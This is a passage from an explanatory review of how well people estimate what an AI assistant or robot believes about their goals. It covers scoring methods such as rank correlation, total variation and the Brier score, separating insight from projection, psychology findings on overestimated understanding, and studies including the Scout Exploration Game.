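Pausing to ask for estimates can also change the feedback that the study is meant to explain. A traveller who has to say how much the assistant thinks they care about privacy may start to look for signs that it neglects privacy, and then correct it. Yuan and colleagues asked for estimates only after every second round of proposals, to avoid overwhelming players, and hid the answers from the scouts so that the scouts could not learn from them. The questions may still have changed the players' feedback.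 *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025), which describes the trial of a patrolling robot in a Spanish healthcare centre, reports that even the researchers' regular observation seemed to influence how staff behaved. The simplest check is to leave some users unquestioned. If they make fewer corrections than the others, the questions probably caused the difference.

Researchers can sometimes infer a user's estimate from behaviour instead of asking for it. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards, and analysed data from 30 of them. Each teacher ended the session when they were certain that the agent knew the rule, and earned up to an extra dollar for stopping at the right moment. Teachers who tried to stop too early had overestimated what the agent knew, while those who kept placing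 cards after it had learned the rule had probably underestimated it. One version of the agent estimated what the teacher thought it knew and spoke up when the teacher seemed to be wrong. Teachers gave this version significantly more informative cards, but their confidence ratings did not differ significantly between versions, so the ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that people's moves partly revealed their mental model of a virtual agent as they steered an avatar past it on a grid. But behaviour has other causes. For example, a bored teacher may stop early without believing that the lesson is over. Researchers who infer a user's estimate from their corrections also cannot use that estimate to explain the same corrections, because the reasoning would be circular.

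### Scoring the answer

*Kendall's rank correlation* (τ), the score that Yuan and colleagues used, compares the order of importance in two sets of weights. For every pair of goals, it checks whether both sets rank the same goal higher. With n goals, C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. The travel user thinks the assistant ranks their goals as time, cost, comfort, privacy, but it actually ranks them as cost, comfort, time, privacy. Four goals make six pairs. The two rankings disagree on time against cost and time against comfort and agree on the other four pairs, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

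A τ of 0.33 is weak evidence of insight. With four goals, τ can take only seven values, and 9 of the 24 possible orders score 0.33 or better, so random guessing would do at least as well 37.5% of the time. The score also doesn't reflect the sizes of the weights. Someone who guessed 0.24, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.23 would get the order right and score 1.00 without noticing how heavily the assistant weights cost. Ties need a separate rule, because the scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game started with equal weights on all goals, which left players no order to get right.

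*Total variation distance* takes the sizes into account. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights:

TV(e, m) = ½ Σ |eᵢ − mᵢ|.

For the travel user, the distance is ½ (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.25, so a quarter of the weight in their estimate is on the wrong goals. The distance is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and 1 when no goal has weight in both, but scores near 1 are rare when every goal has some weight. A person with no opinion who gave all four goals 0.25 would be only 0.20 away from m, closer than the travel user.

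The same formula can score a user's estimate of the assistant's uncertainty. The assistant's starting probabilities were 0.2 for time-first and 0.8 for cost-first, so a user who guessed 0.7 and 0.3 would be off by ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50.

Researchers usually score predictions by *accuracy*, the share that turn out to be right. Accuracy depends heavily on which questions they ask. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a new way of choosing demonstrations of a robot's behaviour lowered people's scores on easy tests and raised them on difficult ones, so a different mix of questions could have made the same method look helpful or harmful. Researchers also need to compare accuracy with the score a person would get by giving the same answer every time. If an assistant picks the cheapest flight in 90% of the questions, a person who always answers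 "the cheapest" will be right 90% of the time.

A user is well *calibrated* if, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the user's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. If the travel user is 90% sure that the assistant will propose the direct flight and it proposes the layover, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. At 50% confidence, the score would have been 0.25. Calibration matters for correction because a user whose prediction is wrong may still check the booking if they are unsure, but has no reason to if they are certain.

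### Telling insight from projection

The travel user's estimate nearly matches their own goals, with a rank correlation of 1.00 and a total variation distance of ½ (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) = 0.05. When asked what the assistant believed about their goals, the user described the goals themselves. This is called *projection*, and it is the central problem for any measure of the estimation gap because it can't be detected when a system has learned the user's goals well.

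Suppose the user books two direct flights, as in the earlier example, and never changes their estimate. The assistant's belief moves closer to the user's goals, and the user's score improves as it does.

| Direct flights booked | Assistant's weight on time | τ between e and m | Distance between e and m | Distance between θ and m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
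| Two | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

After two bookings, the user appears to know almost exactly what the assistant believes, although only the assistant has learned anything. The last column gives the score of a pure projector, who repeats their own goals and also ends up with a good score of 0.08. If a study measured only the distance between e and m, users would seem to come to understand the assistant with experience.

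Psychologists study this problem between people as *meta-accuracy*, which *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions* defines as how accurately a person infers what others think of them. *ARRMA* cites a median correlation of 0.58 between how people expected others to judge their personality traits and how those others did judge them. That correlation could reflect insight or projection, because people whose friends see them as they see themselves would do well by reporting their self-image. According to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, researchers once concluded that people generally assume others share their view of themselves, but later work found some insight beyond that, especially for visible traits such as extraversion. Researchers had to account for people's self-perceptions to detect this insight.

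The most convincing remedy is to include trials in which the system is deliberately given a wrong belief about the user's goal. If the assistant believes that a time-first traveller is a bargain hunter, the traveller will score well only by working out what it believes, rather than assuming it knows their real goal. *False belief* tests in psychology work the same way, because people who answer from their own knowledge will mispredict someone who has been misled. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) gave 155 people a task of this kind, in which they could predict a robot's behaviour only by working out what it could perceive. Habibian and colleagues did something comparable for preferences by controlling which ones their robot was unsure about.

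The wrong belief has to show in the system's behaviour, or users will have no fair chance of detecting it. Researchers should also mix trials in which the system is wrong with ones in which it is right, because otherwise a user who distrusts every assistant will look perceptive. *ARRMA* describes a related design in which students followed a script for how to behave towards another person. Their behaviour no longer reflected their personality, yet they still predicted accurately how the other person judged them.

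When researchers cannot control what the system believes, they can compare users with the pure projector, which requires a separate measure of the user's goals. In the travel example, the projector's distance from m is 0.30 and the user's is 0.25, so the user does better by 0.05. This difference is the same in every row of the table, which is consistent with the user's estimate never changing. The user's rank correlation is never better than the projector's. Assigning goals to participants makes θ easy to know but does not prevent projection. In the scout game, each player's assigned goals stayed on the screen throughout, so players could copy them as their estimates.

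Holding θ constant statistically is a further option. For a single user, researchers can ask how far the estimate has moved from the user's goals towards the system's belief, and find the value of w that best fits

e = θ + w(m − θ).

A w of 0 is pure projection and a w of 1 is a perfect estimate. By least squares, the travel user's w is 0.025/0.14, or about 0.18, so their estimate is less than a fifth of the way from θ to m. With many users, w can be estimated by regressing their estimates on both θ and m. Both methods fail when θ and m are nearly equal. After two bookings, for example, the assistant's weights before rounding are 0.425, 0.30, 0.175 and 0.10. The user's unchanged estimate would then give a w of 0.00625/0.00875, or about 0.71, because θ and m are so close. This is another reason to include trials in which the system is wrong.

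Prediction questions must be chosen with the same care. In the earlier example of flights that differ only in time and cost, a flight that is 0.1 worse on cost needs a time advantage of more than 0.05 to be the better choice under the user's goals, and more than 0.225 under the assistant's belief about them. Only questions with a time advantage between those two figures can distinguish a projector from someone who knows what the assistant believes. Outside that range, both give the same answer, so a projector would get full marks on a test made up of such questions.

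Some errors have causes other than projection, and accuracy that projection can't explain doesn't always come from insight. A user who assumes that all travel assistants look for bargains would come close to m without having observed anything about this one. *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions* notes that judgements of people have shared and distinctive components, and the same is true here. Researchers can test for distinctive knowledge by also scoring each user's estimate against the assistant's beliefs about other users. If the estimate matches those beliefs just as well as it matches the assistant's beliefs about that user, the user knows about assistants in general but not what this one has learned about him or her.

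### Feeling of understanding in a healthcare centre

Asking people how well they understand a system is much easier than testing them. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, did both with 31 nursing staff who worked alongside a robot for up to five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms in a rehabilitation unit and sent alerts to the staff's phones if it detected a fall, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. The questions were about how the robot worked, not what it believed about anyone's goals. The study is still valuable here because it measured both how well staff thought they understood certain facts and how well they actually understood them, over time and in a real workplace.

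The staff completed 105 questionnaires in total, before and after a tutorial and then weekly. Each questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alarm, with five options each. Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to between 0 and 1. The average rating correlated strongly (r = 0.80) with how well people said they understood the robot overall.

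The researchers separated questions that participants had a way to learn about from those they did not. The 19 people who completed questionnaires before and after the tutorial became more confident about both kinds of question.

| | Tested understanding, before → after | Self-rated understanding, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.13 → 0.42 | 0.14 → 0.53 |
| Not covered | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.41 |

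The rise from 0.24 to 0.30 was not statistically significant. The other three were.

The gap between self-ratings and test scores grew with use of the robot. People who spent more hours logged in to its app rated themselves higher, both on things they could have learned (r = 0.62) and on things they could not (r = 0.30). Their test scores were barely higher on the learnable items (r = 0.10, not significant) and were lower on the unlearnable ones (r = −0.40). The researchers suggest that the robot sometimes worked counterintuitively and that nothing corrected people's assumptions. Many of those with middling confidence said they had guessed.

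The fall is less certain than the divergence. The researchers calculated the correlations as if 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people were independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Some questions also moved into the learnable group once a participant had asked the robot for a relevant explanation, so heavy and light users were not always scored on the same items. When the researchers compared people by weeks worked instead of hours of use, the differences were not significant, though for self-ratings they went in the same direction. Even so, nothing in the data suggests that growing confidence reflects growing knowledge. Staff who had worked with the robot for at least a month scored an average of 0.17 on unlearnable items, slightly below the 0.20 expected from guessing among five options.

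Someone measuring the estimation gap can therefore use self-ratings as a measure of confidence to compare with a test score, but not as a substitute for that score.

### Choosing the questions actively

Users will not answer hundreds of questions, so some researchers choose each question for how much it will reveal. They list the views a user might have of the system and assign each a probability. They then pick the question whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about which view the user holds.

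Suppose a traveller is equally likely to think that the assistant holds θ or that it holds m. Asking which of two flights the assistant will pick is useless if they differ only in comfort, because the traveller will expect it to pick the more comfortable one either way. It is better to ask about two flights where one is 0.15 better on time and 0.1 worse on cost than the other. The traveller will expect the assistant to book that flight only if they think it holds θ. If travellers answer in line with what they think 90% of the time, one answer moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits.

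Qian and colleagues built their Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS) method on this principle and tested it online with 33 people. They told participants in words what a simulated robot was trying to do, then used three quizzes of four questions each to work out what each person believed. In a rescue task with 24 candidate beliefs (the possible orders of four jobs), PPS identified the exact belief for 12 people and a near-identical one for another 7. In a navigation task with 32 candidates, it identified the exact belief for only 2 people and the closest alternative for 12. Random guessing would have been right for about one person in each task.

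Near misses were common because the closest alternatives produced the same behavior as the right answer in about 96% of situations. A near miss may be good enough for predicting whether a user will foresee the robot's next move, but it is a more serious problem when studying what users think the robot is aiming for. The reference answers used for scoring were also doubtful, because participants' answers agreed with what they had read on an average of 9.1 of the 12 questions in the rescue task but only 6.0 in the navigation task. Some participants may therefore never have held the belief that PPS was meant to infer.

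A *particle filter* allows for many more candidates. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) represents a person's possible beliefs about a robot's reward function as a cloud of points, each standing for one set of weights. Each test answer divides the space of weights in two, and points on the side that fits the answer become more likely. If a traveller predicts that the assistant in the example above will book the faster flight, those are the points where the weight on time is more than two-thirds of the weight on cost. The next question can then target the remaining uncertainty. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) used the same kind of filter to plan a fixed set of lessons for all its participants, so the filter modelled a hypothetical learner and did not measure any participant's beliefs.

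These methods can only identify a user's theory if their model includes it. If the candidates leave out the theory that the direct seats had sold out, the method will assign a user who holds it to whichever candidate fits best, perhaps with great confidence. All three studies also concern robots whose behaviour stays fixed. With an assistant that is still learning, researchers would have to freeze its belief during the questions or update the answer key after every change.

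### Checklist for judging a published figure

- Read the exact question. It should ask what the system believes about the user's goals, and not whether users feel understood or know how the system works.
- Find out how the researchers obtained the system's belief, and whether they recorded it at the moment they asked the user.
- Compare the score with what a person would get by guessing, by giving every goal equal weight and by repeating their own goals.
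- Look for trials in which the system was wrong. Without them, a high score may be projection.
- For prediction accuracy, count only the questions to which the user's goals and the system's belief give different answers.
- If the study also measured corrections, check whether it had a group of users who were not asked for estimates.
- Count people, not questionnaires, when judging how precise the figure is.

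## Why people misjudge what a listener or learner has understood

People explaining something to a friend know what they mean but have to infer how much the friend has understood. A user correcting an assistant has the same problem. Psychologists have studied it between people by asking speakers and teachers how well others understood them, then comparing their answers with what the others actually understood. People usually err by overestimating how much others know of what is in their minds. A user who made this mistake with an assistant would think its belief about their goals was more accurate than it is.

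### Speakers who think they are clear

In *The illusion of transparency*, Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) described a general tendency to overestimate how well others can discern one's inner states. They found it in people who lied, people who hid their disgust at an unpleasant drink, and people who witnessed what looked like an emergency. Liars expected about half of their audience to catch them, but only about a quarter did, according to the psychology blog You Are Not So Smart (2010). Gilovich and colleagues think that people start from their own experience and adjust too little for the fact that others don't share it. In the formula e = θ + w(m − θ), such a person would have a w below 1. A user who is tired of layovers may assume that their irritation is obvious, even if they typed only "ok, thanks".

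Unlike liars, most users want their assistant to understand them. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, studied people who were trying to be clear. In each of 40 pairs, one person read out 16 ambiguous sentences and tried to convey a particular meaning of each to the other. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. Speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous. After each one, they turned away so they couldn't see the listener's face, and guessed whether the listener had understood.

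Speakers thought listeners had understood 72% of their sentences, but listeners had understood 61%, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

| | Speaker thought the listener understood | Speaker thought the listener misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 |

The Chicago Maroon and Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* both report that listeners had misunderstood 46% of the sentences that speakers thought were successful. That doesn't fit the other figures, which agree if speakers instead overlooked 46% of the misunderstandings and wrongly suspected one in 12% of the sentences that listeners had understood. With 39% of sentences misunderstood and 61% understood, speakers would then have thought about 72% were successful (0.46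 × 39 + 0.88 × 61 ≈ 72). If users misjudged an assistant at these rates, and it misunderstood them as often, they would miss a needed correction more than twice as often as they made a needless one.

Knowing the intended meaning is not enough to explain the error. Keysar and Henly told 37 other people what each speaker meant and played them the recordings. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the sentences, slightly below the actual figure. Keysar suggested that speaking takes attention that speakers need to judge the listener. Speakers also know where they paused or added stress, and may overrate how much these cues convey. Schonwlad reports that speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity was in a single word, such as "letter", which no intonation can resolve. People who read a log of someone else's corrections to an AI system are in the overhearers' position.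 They may judge the system's belief better than the person who made the corrections, so researchers shouldn't substitute them for that person.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) reports a similar, preregistered test with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers. Each of 12 phrases had four possible meanings, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For instance, "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair or anger at someone for being late. Speakers also predicted whether a person who knew no Chinese would understand each recording. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans, who had the phrases and possible meanings in English.

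| Listeners | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' own estimate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 70% | 85% | 44% |
| American | 50% | 65% | 35% |

Speakers took the language barrier into account but still overestimated the Americans' understanding by 15 percentage points. Listeners overestimated their own understanding even more. They didn't know the intended meaning, so privileged knowledge can't have caused their error.

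Confidence was also a poor guide to which messages were misunderstood. The correlation between speakers' confidence and Chinese listeners' accuracy averaged only 0.23. In 61% of cases, the speaker and the Chinese listener both thought the message had got through. They were wrong in 48% of those cases, and in a real conversation neither would have had a reason to try again.

### The curse of knowledge

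The *curse of knowledge* is people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they judge someone who doesn't know it. It pushes a user's estimate of what the AI believes towards their own goals and is one possible cause of projection.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) tested adults on a version of the false-belief tests that psychologists give to young children. Adults who knew the outcome of an event were worse at judging what another person believed about it. They made more of these errors when their own knowledge made the wrong answer seem reasonable. By analogy, a traveller with a common goal, such as speed, might more readily assume that an assistant knows it than a traveller with an unusual goal would.

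Later work has weakened this finding. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with large samples and estimated a smaller effect. An atlas of replication attempts kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists one attempt for Birch and Bloom's study, a student project that did not replicate the result.

Replications of related effects have had mixed results. The curse of knowledge grew out of research on hindsight, in which people who know how something turned out overrate how predictable it was. For *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an early experiment on this effect, FORRT lists two failed replications and a successful one with 890 participants. *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, a 2003 study by Keysar and colleagues, found that people often fail to use what they know about a partner's beliefs when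 they interpret the partner's instructions. FORRT lists a student project that reproduced this finding.

The evidence is therefore stronger that speakers overestimate how well listeners understand them, which Lau and colleagues also found in another language with three times as many pairs. People seem to show little or no bias when they judge someone's belief as observers, and a larger bias when they are trying to get a message across. Participants may project less in studies where they only watch an AI system than in studies where they correct it.

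### How partners check understanding

People in conversation can check that they have understood each other instead of guessing. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this process *grounding*. In their account, two people can treat what a speaker says as shared only once the listener has given evidence of understanding it. The evidence may be continued attention, an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh", or a reply that makes sense only if the listener has understood. If the reply doesn't fit, the speaker can correct the misunderstanding. Partners look for enough evidence for their current purpose, so a travel agent will read back a passport number but not a remark about the weather. The medium also limits the evidence, because people can't see each other frown on the telephone or interrupt each other by letter.

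Clark's approach treats conversation as joint action, in which people do more than exchange information. A 1998 paper by Barr and Keysar drew on this approach for principles of designing cooperative systems.

Many AI systems give users little of this evidence. When a viewer rejects a video, a recommender doesn't confirm that it has registered the rejection. The viewer sees only the next list, which also reflects popularity and other ranking factors. A robot arm has no facial expression to show that it has misunderstood a demonstration. A chatbot can write "Got it, you prefer direct flights", but it may do so whether or not the preference will affect its next booking.

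A system's reply can also make it seem to have learned less than it has. In the earlier example, the travel assistant would still propose the layover after the first direct booking, so a user who knew its original belief might conclude that the booking had taught it nothing.

Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment allowed no feedback or turn-taking, so it applies most directly to emails, voicemails and other one-way messages. But they doubt that conversation removes the problem, because research on how people repair misunderstandings in conversation rarely checks whether they end up understanding each other correctly. They cite a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the handovers as high quality.

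Feedback can be ambiguous too. Lau and colleagues describe a travel agent who asked a man called Y. Bassok for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", which she heard as "why", so she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He then told her that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. She took the last two letters for "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

### Good examples for the wrong learner

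Tutors can misjudge what their pupils know even when they can question them. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research in which college students taught eighth-graders about the circulatory system for up to two hours. Afterwards, the tutors tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew. Such sessions are too complicated to show why, so Aboody and colleagues designed a simpler task.

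In one experiment, researchers told 20 people that a machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it, whether or not blocks A, C and D are there too. They asked each person for between 3 and 20 examples that would teach this rule to someone who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers produced an average of 8.2 examples. Their average confidence that a learner would work out the rule was 6.05 out of 7, and nobody gave a rating below 5. Ten learners then studied each teacher's examples and predicted whether the machine would light up for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks.

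Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The rest judged an average of 71% of the combinations correctly. When asked to explain the machine, 104 learners gave the correct rule and 42 named the wrong combination of blocks. Another 45 had a different kind of theory, for example that the distance between the blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell an English word. The remaining nine gave uninformative answers.

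The teachers might have chosen bad examples, or good examples that did not address what learners were thinking. To find out which, Aboody and colleagues used a standard model of a rational teacher and learner:

p_teacher(D | H) ∝ p_learner(H | D)

p_learner(H | D) ∝ p_teacher(D | H)

H is a hypothesis about the machine and D is a set of examples. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the correct hypothesis. In the second, the learner favours hypotheses that would have led a helpful teacher to choose those examples. The learner can therefore draw conclusions from the teacher's choice as well as from the examples.

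The researchers gave the real teachers' examples to a simulated learner that followed the second equation, and varied the hypotheses it considered. Suppose a teacher shows that B and E work together and that neither works alone. A learner who considers only single blocks and pairs joined by "and" or "or" can then infer that the rule is "B and E". But a learner who also considers "B with either E or C" can't exclude that possibility without seeing B and C fail together.

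The table shows how many of the 20 teachers gave examples that led the simulated learner to assign more than 95% probability to the correct rule. For comparison, the researchers also tested a learner that treated the examples as randomly chosen.

| Hypotheses the learner considers | Learner assumes a helpful teacher | Learner assumes random examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 simple rules | 15 | 13 |
| 120 rules, including ones that mix "and" with "or" | 5 | 2 |

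Most teachers had therefore chosen well for a learner who considered only a few hypotheses. Real learners considered more, and even the longer list of hypotheses included no rules about spacing or spelling.

In a second experiment, Aboody and colleagues gave the same examples to 200 new learners, but first narrowed the hypotheses they would consider by showing them two similar machines that responded only to which blocks were on top. The share who stated the correct rule rose from 52% to 75%. The number with the wrong kind of theory fell from 45 to 7, while the number who named the wrong blocks barely changed, from 42 to 39. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer learners holding theories that the teachers' examples had failed to address.

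The evidence about what the teachers believed is less direct, because nobody asked them what learners might be thinking. The teachers may not have thought of the other hypotheses, or they may have assumed that their examples ruled those hypotheses out. Aboody and colleagues leave this open. In both cases, teachers would overestimate how sure learners were of the right rule. The experiment can't show by how much, because a rating of 6.05 out of 7 doesn't translate into a predicted percentage of learners who will succeed.

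### Showing and telling

A teacher can also go wrong when the learner perceives things differently from the teacher. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths compared explanations with demonstrations in a cooperative teaching game. Differences in perception harmed explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

Users could overestimate how well an assistant understands their goals, whether they describe what they want or choose a specific option. Someone who asks a travel assistant for "a comfortable flight" may mean a quiet one, while the assistant has data only on legroom. Because the request seems clear to the user, they may overestimate how well the assistant has understood it. If the user books a particular flight instead, there is no confusion about which flight they mean, but the booking doesn't show whether they chose it for speed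 or comfort. A user who finds the reason obvious may assume that the assistant has understood it too.

### Whether the findings apply to machines

Gilovich and colleagues' explanation depends much more on the person trying to be understood than on the listener. Users know their own goals just as vividly when the listener is a machine. The Mandarin speakers overestimated how well they were understood even by listeners they knew could not understand Chinese, so knowing that a partner is very different reduces the error but does not remove it.

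People may overestimate understanding more when their partner seems similar to them. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky et al., 2010) found that people trying to convey ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with strangers. People were also more likely to reach for an object that only they could see when following a friend's directions than when following a stranger's. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren et al., 2026) found that Italians overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern. A chatbot that writes fluently and remembers past conversations may seem more like a friend than a robot arm does, and its users may overestimate its understanding more. This is a conjecture, because the partners in these experiments were people.

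These findings may not apply to AI systems, partly because the systems also learn from behaviour that people never intended as a message. The speakers and teachers in these experiments were judging whether someone had understood what they deliberately communicated. A video service learns from which videos someone scrolls past, and ChatGPT created most of the memory entries in Dash and colleagues' study without being asked. Users who think only about what they have told a system may therefore underestimate how much it has inferred, even if they overestimate how well it has understood their instructions.

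Machines may also consider very different hypotheses from people. Ham, Arumugam and colleagues point out in *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students* that standard models of teaching assume that teacher and learner share a set of hypotheses and possible examples. People teach well when this is roughly true. Aboody and colleagues describe an experiment in which teachers who could convey a rectangle only by placing two markers almost always put them in opposite corners.

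A machine may consider a much wider or much narrower range of hypotheses than a user imagines. A recommender might detect that every flight the user booked was at the top of the page, a pattern that a human travel agent would ignore. The assistant in the earlier example, however, considers only time-first and cost-first travellers. If a user books direct flights because changing planes in a wheelchair is difficult, the assistant will conclude that they are time-first and become more certain with each further booking. The user may think that the assistant is gradually learning why they book direct flights, but it has no way of representing their reason.

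Users can also underestimate what a machine has understood, as some teachers of Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting agent probably did when they kept teaching it after it had learned the rule. People may start from a stereotype, such as that computers take everything literally, instead of from their own point of view. Their errors would then depend on how far the system differs from the stereotype, and they could either overestimate or underestimate what it has understood.

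Research on machines that teach people supports the idea that teaching suffers when teacher and learner represent the material differently. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), simulated teachers showed 480 people the categories of a few items on a grid, and the people then categorised the rest. Some teachers worked from a grid with the items in different places. An error-free teacher whose grid matched the student's poorly (0.3 on the researchers' scale) taught about as well as one that had 40% of the categories wrong but whose grid matched well (0.8). If the same is true when people teach machines, knowing exactly what they want won't make up for misunderstanding how the system represents it.

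For a direct comparison, researchers could use the block machine and show every teacher the same learner's answers, but tell half of them that the learner was a person and half that it was a program. Any difference between the two groups' estimates would come from their ideas about machines. In a further experiment, researchers could use a program as the learner and choose its set of hypotheses, making it wider or narrower than a person's. Teachers would estimate, in per cent, how likely the program was to have settled on the correct rule. Because the researchers would know the actual probability, they could measure the size of the teachers' error as well as its direction.

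## How well people read robots that learn their preferences

Speakers and tutors usually overestimate how much others have understood, but people who teach robots can either overestimate or underestimate what the robot has learned. The direction of the error seems to depend on what the robot shows them while it learns. Researchers can also measure the estimation gap most directly with robots, because they can read a robot's beliefs from its software.

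### The Scout Exploration Game

In the scout game, which Yuan and colleagues published in July 2022, three scouts must find a safe route across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more tiles or collect gold. Each player received one of seven sets of percentage weights for these goals. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except gold.

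Only the player knew the weights, but the scouts did all the moving. After the player accepted or rejected their proposed routes, the scouts updated their belief and moved without proposing again, so players couldn't keep rejecting routes until the right one appeared. The scouts always proposed the best routes according to their current belief, so if all three ignored the suspicious devices when the player's mission was to investigate them, the player had a sign that the belief was wrong.

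The scouts learned from a player's answers in two steps. They first assumed that a player tends to accept routes that serve the player's goals. They then compared the answers with the others the player could have given, assuming that players choose the combination that will bring the scouts' belief closest to the truth. This second assumption implies that players know roughly what the scouts believe.

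Yuan and colleagues analysed 135 players, 45 in each of three groups. Players used four sliders to estimate what the scouts believed about the players' goals. The proposals-only group saw each route on the map with a sentence identifying it. The brief-explanation group was also told the route's main benefit, for example that it was among the best 1% for saving time. The full-explanation group was told all of this, plus how the route would set back the other goals and how the scouts' weights were changing. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups, so any difference in what the scouts learned had to come from the players' answers.

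| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (τ) between the scouts' belief and the player's goals | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Change in players' estimates from start to end | No improvement (P = 0.776) | Improved (P = 0.002) | Improved (P = 0.007) |
| When players' estimates settled | – | Three-quarters of the way through | Halfway through |
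| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

Players who got no explanations made no more accurate estimates at the end of the game than at the beginning, even though they had judged proposals in about 15 rounds on average. From the halfway point, players who got full explanations were more accurate than both other groups. Players who got brief explanations were more accurate than those who got none only at the end of the game (P = 0.026).

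The full explanations described how the scouts' weights were changing, which comes close to telling players the answer to the slider question. The full-explanation group's success therefore shows that people can take in a belief when a system describes it to them, even during a demanding game, but it is little evidence that they can infer one from behaviour. The proposals-only group is the better test of inference, and its players made no measurable progress.

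Fuller explanations improved the players' estimates, but the scouts' learning did not differ between the two groups with explanations. Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Players may have been too busy with three scouts' messages and a complicated map to attend to the extra detail. The feedback may also have been too coarse for the detail to matter, because accepting or rejecting three proposals allows only eight combinations of answers. A player who realises that the scouts undervalue time will accept the fast route and reject the slow ones, whether they think the scouts' weight on time is 0.10 or 0.20.

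More accurate estimates did not bring more trust either. Every five rounds, players rated their confidence in the scouts and the chance that the scouts' actions would do harm, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. One explanation Yuan and colleagues suggest is that players in all three groups had little reason to distrust the scouts, because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake.

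The players were undergraduates who took part for course credit and had passed a test on the rules. The researchers excluded 19 of them for failing attention checks, then 13 more whose alignment scores were outliers, including seven from the full-explanation group. Removing people based on the outcome being measured reduces the spread within each group, which can make differences between groups look more certain than they are.

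### Could the players have reported their own goals?

A player who copied their own goals onto the sliders would have scored about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the group, because those are the correlations (τ) between the scouts' beliefs and the players' goals. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.2 means that the two rankings agree on 60% of pairs of goals, and a τ of 0.5 means that they agree on 75%. Players who copied their own goals would therefore have seemed to read the scouts better when they had explanations, but only because the scouts in those groups had learned more. The advantage of either kind of explanation over proposals alone is consistent with players having no insight into what the scouts believed.

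The comparison between brief and full explanations is more informative. The scouts learned about equally well in these two groups, so projectors would have scored about the same in both. But players with full explanations were more accurate at the three points tested in the second half of the game (P values between 0.019 and 0.031), so some of them probably used what the scouts told them. The evidence isn't strong, because these P values are modest and the scouts' own correlation was also slightly higher with full explanations.

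Pure projection doesn't fit the proposals-only group well either. The scouts in this group moved closer to the players' goals during the game (P = 0.007), which would have raised the scores of players who were projecting, but the players' scores did not rise. However, the scouts ended at only about 0.2, so the increase from projection would have been small and easy to miss.

These comparisons between groups can't show how far any individual player's estimate had moved from their own goals towards the scouts' belief. The main article doesn't report how closely players' estimates matched their own goals. However, the game recorded all the weights needed to separate insight from projection by regression, and Yuan and colleagues put their data in a public archive. Early rounds would be especially useful, because the scouts had learned least by then and a player who assumed the scouts already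 knew their goals would have scored worst.

### Guessing a goal from movement alone

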